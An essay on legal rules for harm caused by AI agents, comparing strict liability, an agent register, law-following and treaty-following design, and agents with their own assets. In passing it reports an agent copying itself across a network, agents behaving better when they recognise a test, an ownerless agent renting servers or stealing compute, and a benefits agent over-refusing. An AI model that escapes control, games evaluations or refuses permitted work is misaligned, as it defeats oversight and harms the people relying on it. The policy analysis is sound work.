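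She could complain to the data protection regulator, which can demand records that she cannot. It must update her on the complaint within three months, but it does not have to resolve it by then, and in most countries it cannot award her compensation. Meanwhile, she may be running out of time to sue for discrimination. Germany's equal treatment act, as passed in 2006, gave claimants two months, with an exception for those who missed the deadline through no fault of their own.

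If she gets to court with enough evidence, she should win. The court might award her a few thousand euros, but not the flat, and order the company to stop using surnames. The order would bind only that company, so unless the developer corrects the agent, it will rank her as it did before if she applies to the other 199 landlords who use it.

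## Which rules would close the gaps?

The applicant who was refused a tenancy faces an enforcement gap. The woman whom an untraceable agent described as having been evicted may face an attribution gap. Each of the five main proposals for new rules addresses one of these gaps better than the other.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes, even if they took all reasonable care. All duties stay with people and companies, and compulsory insurance ensures they can pay. Many countries already require drivers to insure their cars, and EU law makes each member state run a fund for victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles.

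The European Parliament proposed a similar system for AI in 2020, in the resolution that denied AI systems legal personality. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm, and would have had to buy insurance. The Commission instead proposed the fault-based directive that it later withdrew. O'Keefe and colleagues cite several legal scholars who would make principals strictly liable for their agents' wrongs, much as employers are liable for the wrongs of their employees.

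Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), strict liability would also remove a bad incentive that the legal scholar Noam Kolt has identified. If a company's liability depends on how far it controls its agent, it can reduce that liability by controlling the agent less.

But a strict liability law must also specify which harms count. The Parliament's text covered non-material harm only if it led to a verifiable economic loss, so an applicant who missed a viewing would have received nothing. To protect human rights, a legislature would have to list unequal treatment and loss of privacy as harms in themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a smaller change, extending negligence law to purely financial losses that an agent causes by acting unlawfully.

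The main drawback is that careful companies pay for accidents they could not have prevented. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies may avoid agents altogether if they cannot manage and insure the risk. Insurance spreads the cost but can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. In the earlier example, 200 landlords turned down 176,000 applications from people with foreign names. If 1% of those rejections each led to an award of €3,000, the total would be €5.28 million, or an average of €26,400 per landlord. A landlord who had to pay that would soon look for a different agent, but would have much less reason to if an insurer covered it and charged the same premium whichever agent the landlord used.

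Scholars disagree about whether insurers would set premiums more carefully than that. More than 40 of them discussed the subject at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants thought rules adapted from employers' or corporate liability could give private companies adequate incentives. Others pointed to cyber insurance, which does not seem to have led companies to improve their security.

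The comparison with cyber insurance is a fair warning, but an insurer can measure bias more easily than security. It could test the agent with invented applications before quoting a price. Even if premiums changed nobody's behaviour, insurance would still pay victims who claimed.

Because immunity often blocks claims against governments, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm caused by its lawless AI agents.

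### Registering every agent to an owner

Strict liability is of little use to a victim who cannot find out whose agent harmed her. Blycha and colleagues propose a register of agents as part of their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, published in November 2026. Anyone who used an agent for work with real consequences would have to register it to an identified person or company, as owners already do with vehicles and ships. Each entry would be linked to machine-readable documents setting out what the agent may do. The system would work roughly as follows:

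- Before each significant act, a program separate from the agent checks the act against those documents. It can allow the act, refuse it or refer it to a responsible person.
- The agent presents a digital credential to other organisations, whose own systems verify it before dealing with the agent.
- If the agent creates other agents, it must register them too and cannot give them more authority than it has. Their acts remain attributable to the same owner even after they have ceased to exist.
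- If the owner revokes the agent's authority, its credential stops working, and so do the credentials of every agent below it.

An agent may lose its owner because a person dies or a company dissolves. Under AULA, the agent's authority then ends when its credential expires or it goes too long without checking in, and registered parties refuse to deal with it. This makes it harder for the agent to continue. The agent that sold false tenant reports, for example, had to rent a server and find customers, which this rule would have made more difficult. However, the rule does not make anyone answerable for what the agent has already done.

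The obvious objection to registration is that people who want an untraceable agent will not register it. Even if 98 of 100 hosting companies refused unregistered agents, the agent could run on either of the other two. It could also read old forum posts without showing a credential. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers in a network in four of five trials. An agent that could do this in practice might steal computing power instead of renting it.

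Blycha and colleagues accept that determined people could operate outside the system, and that its benefits depend on how many agents are registered. They argue that participants would still refuse to trade with an unregistered agent, so its opportunities would shrink as more organisations joined. This is plausible for banks, some of which already block outside agents from customers' accounts. It is less convincing for landlords, who may prefer a cheap report to one from a registered seller.

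AULA also serves the parties to a contract better than it serves outsiders such as the letting applicant. The public record would not show the owner's name, and only the parties could see the full log of the agent's acts. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would usually have to rely on the general law for a remedy. A statute creating the register should therefore let victims obtain the owner's name and the relevant part of the log.

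The checks would also depend on someone having thought to write down the relevant rule, such as one against using surnames. Blycha and colleagues warn that poor drafting can do more harm than good. They call their statements about preventing failures "design claims", and their simulations were still running when they published. The company Nooriam develops the system's protocols, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

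A legislature could begin with a simpler step, registering agents. Blycha and colleagues summarise a proposal by the American legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three tiers of registration. The lowest would give an agent only an identifier. The middle tier would record its function and responsible deployer in exchange for legal protections, and the highest would add a bond as financial security. The EU already has a register of high-risk AI systems, but it lists systems and their providers, not each agent in use, and it probably leaves out most agents.

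### Requiring law-following design

A registered agent can still break the law, so O'Keefe and colleagues would also regulate how agents are designed. The law could require people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents to ensure that the agents refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. For example, developers might have a duty to take reasonable care, while deployers might be strictly liable if an agent was not law-following. These duties would fall on people and companies, so a legislature could adopt them without making agents legal actors.

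The approval rules would require an agent to reach a minimum score on a legal compliance test before being deployed. O'Keefe and colleagues support this most strongly for government work where lawlessness would threaten life, liberty or the rule of law. They are unsure about private companies, because strict approval could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

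A useful test would need to include many cases. An agent that breaks the law in 1% of cases has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent cases without a violation, and about a 5% chance of getting through 300. Even a long test would prove little if the agent recognised it and behaved better than usual.

The penalties after deployment would include:

- treating the use of a lawless agent as negligence in itself, so that the victim need prove only that it caused her injury
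- punitive damages for a developer that recklessly failed to make its agent law-following
- civil penalties when a lawless agent breaks a legal duty, even if nobody is harmed.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not think penalties are enough for the most serious risks. Unlawful acts by agents can be hard to detect, and victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss. Some companies will have too little money to pay, and government immunities will block other claims.

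The penalties also depend on whether the agent generally followed the law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect even well-designed agents to break the law occasionally, and they treat liability for those breaches as a separate question. If the letting agent had passed its test and then discriminated against one applicant, the applicant would still have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

A court could also cancel the legal effect of what a lawless agent did. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting people withdraw from bad contracts that such an agent induced them to make, and letting courts set aside government orders that the agent issued. In the housing office case, a court could likewise set aside the list of people invited to viewings. This might help the applicants more than damages would, because the office would have to choose again while the flats were still empty.

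Some participants at the Cambridge workshop worried that agents might follow the law too strictly. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and legislators may never have expected some rules to be enforced in every case. Supporters of law-following agents propose choosing which laws an agent must follow and how strictly. A ban on ethnic discrimination in housing is a good candidate for strict compliance because landlords have no legitimate interest in breaking it, even occasionally.

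The workshop also considered whether an agent's refusals could discriminate. An agent might learn that men commit more violent crimes than women and refuse a request from a man that it would accept from a woman. An approval test should therefore check whom the agent refuses as well as what it agrees to do.

Another disagreement was over what counts as reasonable behaviour for an AI system. Under one proposal, an AI system would be unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the average for people and AI systems doing the same activity. That standard would be too lenient in discrimination cases. If human letting agents in a city were as biased as software doing the same job, the software would meet the standard even though both were breaking the law.

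Participants also disagreed about whether to treat AI agents as legal actors. Some thought this would divert attention from developers. Others thought an agent accused of breaching a duty would need some rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal. But few disputed that the threat of liability will deter AI agents in government less than it deters human officials, so the argument for designing agents to follow the law is strongest there.

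### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* extends the proposal to international law. States would deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty the states had chosen. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, the agent would look for provisions that might apply and compare possible interpretations. It might also consult the rulings of a body named in the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that was higher than the states had agreed to accept.

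Designing agents that could not easily breach a treaty is meant to help states trust each other. It would reduce the need for inspections, which governments are reluctant to let rivals carry out on their systems. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* identifies weak enforcement as one of the gaps in existing international rules, and an agent that refused to breach a treaty would avoid some of the difficulty of enforcing it.

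*Treaty-Following AI* proposes treating AI agents' acts as those of the states that deploy them. The agents would not owe duties themselves, and the paper considers legal personality for them unnecessary. The proposal covers only states' agents, so it could apply to the city housing office but not to the private letting company. It focuses on new treaties about AI and leaves existing human rights treaties to later work.

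Some human rights provisions are precise enough for an agent to follow. Article 11 of the Covenant forbids imprisoning someone merely because they cannot fulfil a contract, and Article 6 forbids death sentences for crimes committed by people under 18. An agent that prepared court orders could check a debtor's file or a defendant's date of birth. It would also need to check which provisions its state had accepted. The United States ratified the Covenant with a reservation to the rule on young offenders, although its Supreme Court ended such executions in 2005.

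Many other provisions, such as the ban on "arbitrary" interference with privacy, require legal judgment, which is uneven in current models. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that judges at a 2025 international law competition gave AI-written arguments average to superior marks but found their substantive analysis weak. It also describes an experiment in which models correctly explained how to identify customary international law but then did not use that method. Because models tend to agree with their users, a government's agent might favour whichever interpretation suits the government.

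New treaties could be much more detailed, because agents can read long documents quickly. For example, an annex to a human rights treaty could list the personal data that AI agents working in housing may use. This would make compliance easier to test. But negotiating the annex would be slow, and agents might treat anything it omitted as permitted.

Another problem is that refusing to act can itself infringe a right, which more precise wording would not fix. An agent can comply with a ban on torture by doing nothing, but if a benefits agent stops work whenever it suspects a breach, people who need money for food go without it. A human rights version of the rule would have to make the agent pass doubtful cases to an official within a fixed time instead of refusing.

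States also have less reason to demand that each other's AI agents follow human rights treaties than arms control treaties. A government gains security if its rival's weapons comply with a treaty, but usually gains much less if the rival treats its own tenants fairly. It might still adopt treaty-following agents to restrain its own officials or a future government, which is one reason states accept the authority of human rights courts.

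### Agents with assets of their own

The most radical proposal would give an agent a limited legal personality and some money, so that victims could sue it and collect damages. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a "digital peculium", named after the fund that Roman slaves could trade with. A slave's creditors could normally recover from the master only up to the fund's value.

Supporters at the Cambridge workshop had a different purpose, which was to prevent conflict. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues report the view that secure property rights could encourage agents with their own goals to trade with people instead of fighting them. The proceedings present this as a possible alternative if law-following design is not ready in time. The argument gives little reason to think that victims of an infringement would be paid.

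For those victims, the main danger is that companies would use agents to limit their liability. Suppose the letting company gives its agent €10,000 and the law makes the agent alone liable. If claims totalled €26,400, the average in the earlier example, applicants would receive about 38% of what they were owed. The company would keep its profits and could start again with another agent.

Companies already limit their liability in this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to a pedestrian injured by one of the cabs.

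A legislature could require the agent to hold more money or make the deployer pay any shortfall. Requiring more money would work only if regulators could estimate the likely claims. Making the deployer pay would protect victims, but the agent's fund would then amount to compulsory insurance. The fund would be most useful if the agent outlived its owner, because some money would remain for claims. It would not help if the owner had avoided registering the agent.

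### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Attribution gap | Enforcement gap | New law needed | Agent with no principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability and insurance | Closes it if the victim can identify the deployer | Makes payment more likely, but does not reveal hidden harm | A statute that covers discrimination and loss of privacy | Only a compensation fund would pay |
| Registration | Identifies the owner of a registered agent | Preserves evidence, but victims need access to it | Companies can begin by contract; a general requirement needs a statute | Loses its authority, and participants refuse to deal with it |
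| Law-following design | Does not assign an agent's acts to anyone | Prevents some infringements; adds penalties for lawless agents | Approval rules, and duties on developers and deployers | May still obey the law, but nobody answers if it does not |
| Treaty-following AI | Closes it for states that accept their agents' acts as their own | Prevents some breaches by states | An agreement between states | Does not apply |
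| Agents with their own assets | Makes the agent itself a defendant | Pays only up to the value of the assets | A new legal status | Can pay from any money it still has |

### Which proposals can be combined?

Strict liability, registration and law-following design complement each other, and most countries already combine similar rules for cars. A legislature could make insurance a condition of registration. A victim would use the register to find out whom to claim from, and the insurer would pay. Testing would reduce the number of claims, and insurers could use the results, along with those from a company's due diligence, to set premiums.

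An insurer that covered many of the 200 landlords using the same letting agent might also notice a pattern in their claims that no single landlord could see. It could then raise the premium for everyone using that agent, which would pressure the developer to correct the agent.

Designing an agent to follow treaties takes much the same engineering as designing it to follow the law, so a government could require both in one agent. The government would have to specify what the agent should do if national law required something the treaty prohibited. The safest rule would be for the agent to stop and refer the conflict to an official, who would have to decide by a deadline.

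Giving agents their own assets fits less easily with the other proposals. It undermines strict liability for deployers if the agent is liable in the deployer's place. The two are compatible only if the deployer remains liable for whatever the agent cannot pay.

The woman described as evicted would need two further rules. One would require hosting companies to cut off an unregistered agent promptly once they had good evidence that it was harming someone. The other would use a levy on insured deployers to create a compensation fund, like the one for victims of unidentified drivers. Careful companies would object, with some justification, to paying for harm done by agents that other people had hidden. But without the fund the woman would bear the whole loss, and the companies at least profit from using agents.

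These rules help a letting applicant who never suspects unfair treatment only if somebody else checks. A regulator could use the register to find AI agents that select tenants and test them with invented applications. If it found bias in an agent, it could order the deployers to notify everyone the agent had rejected.
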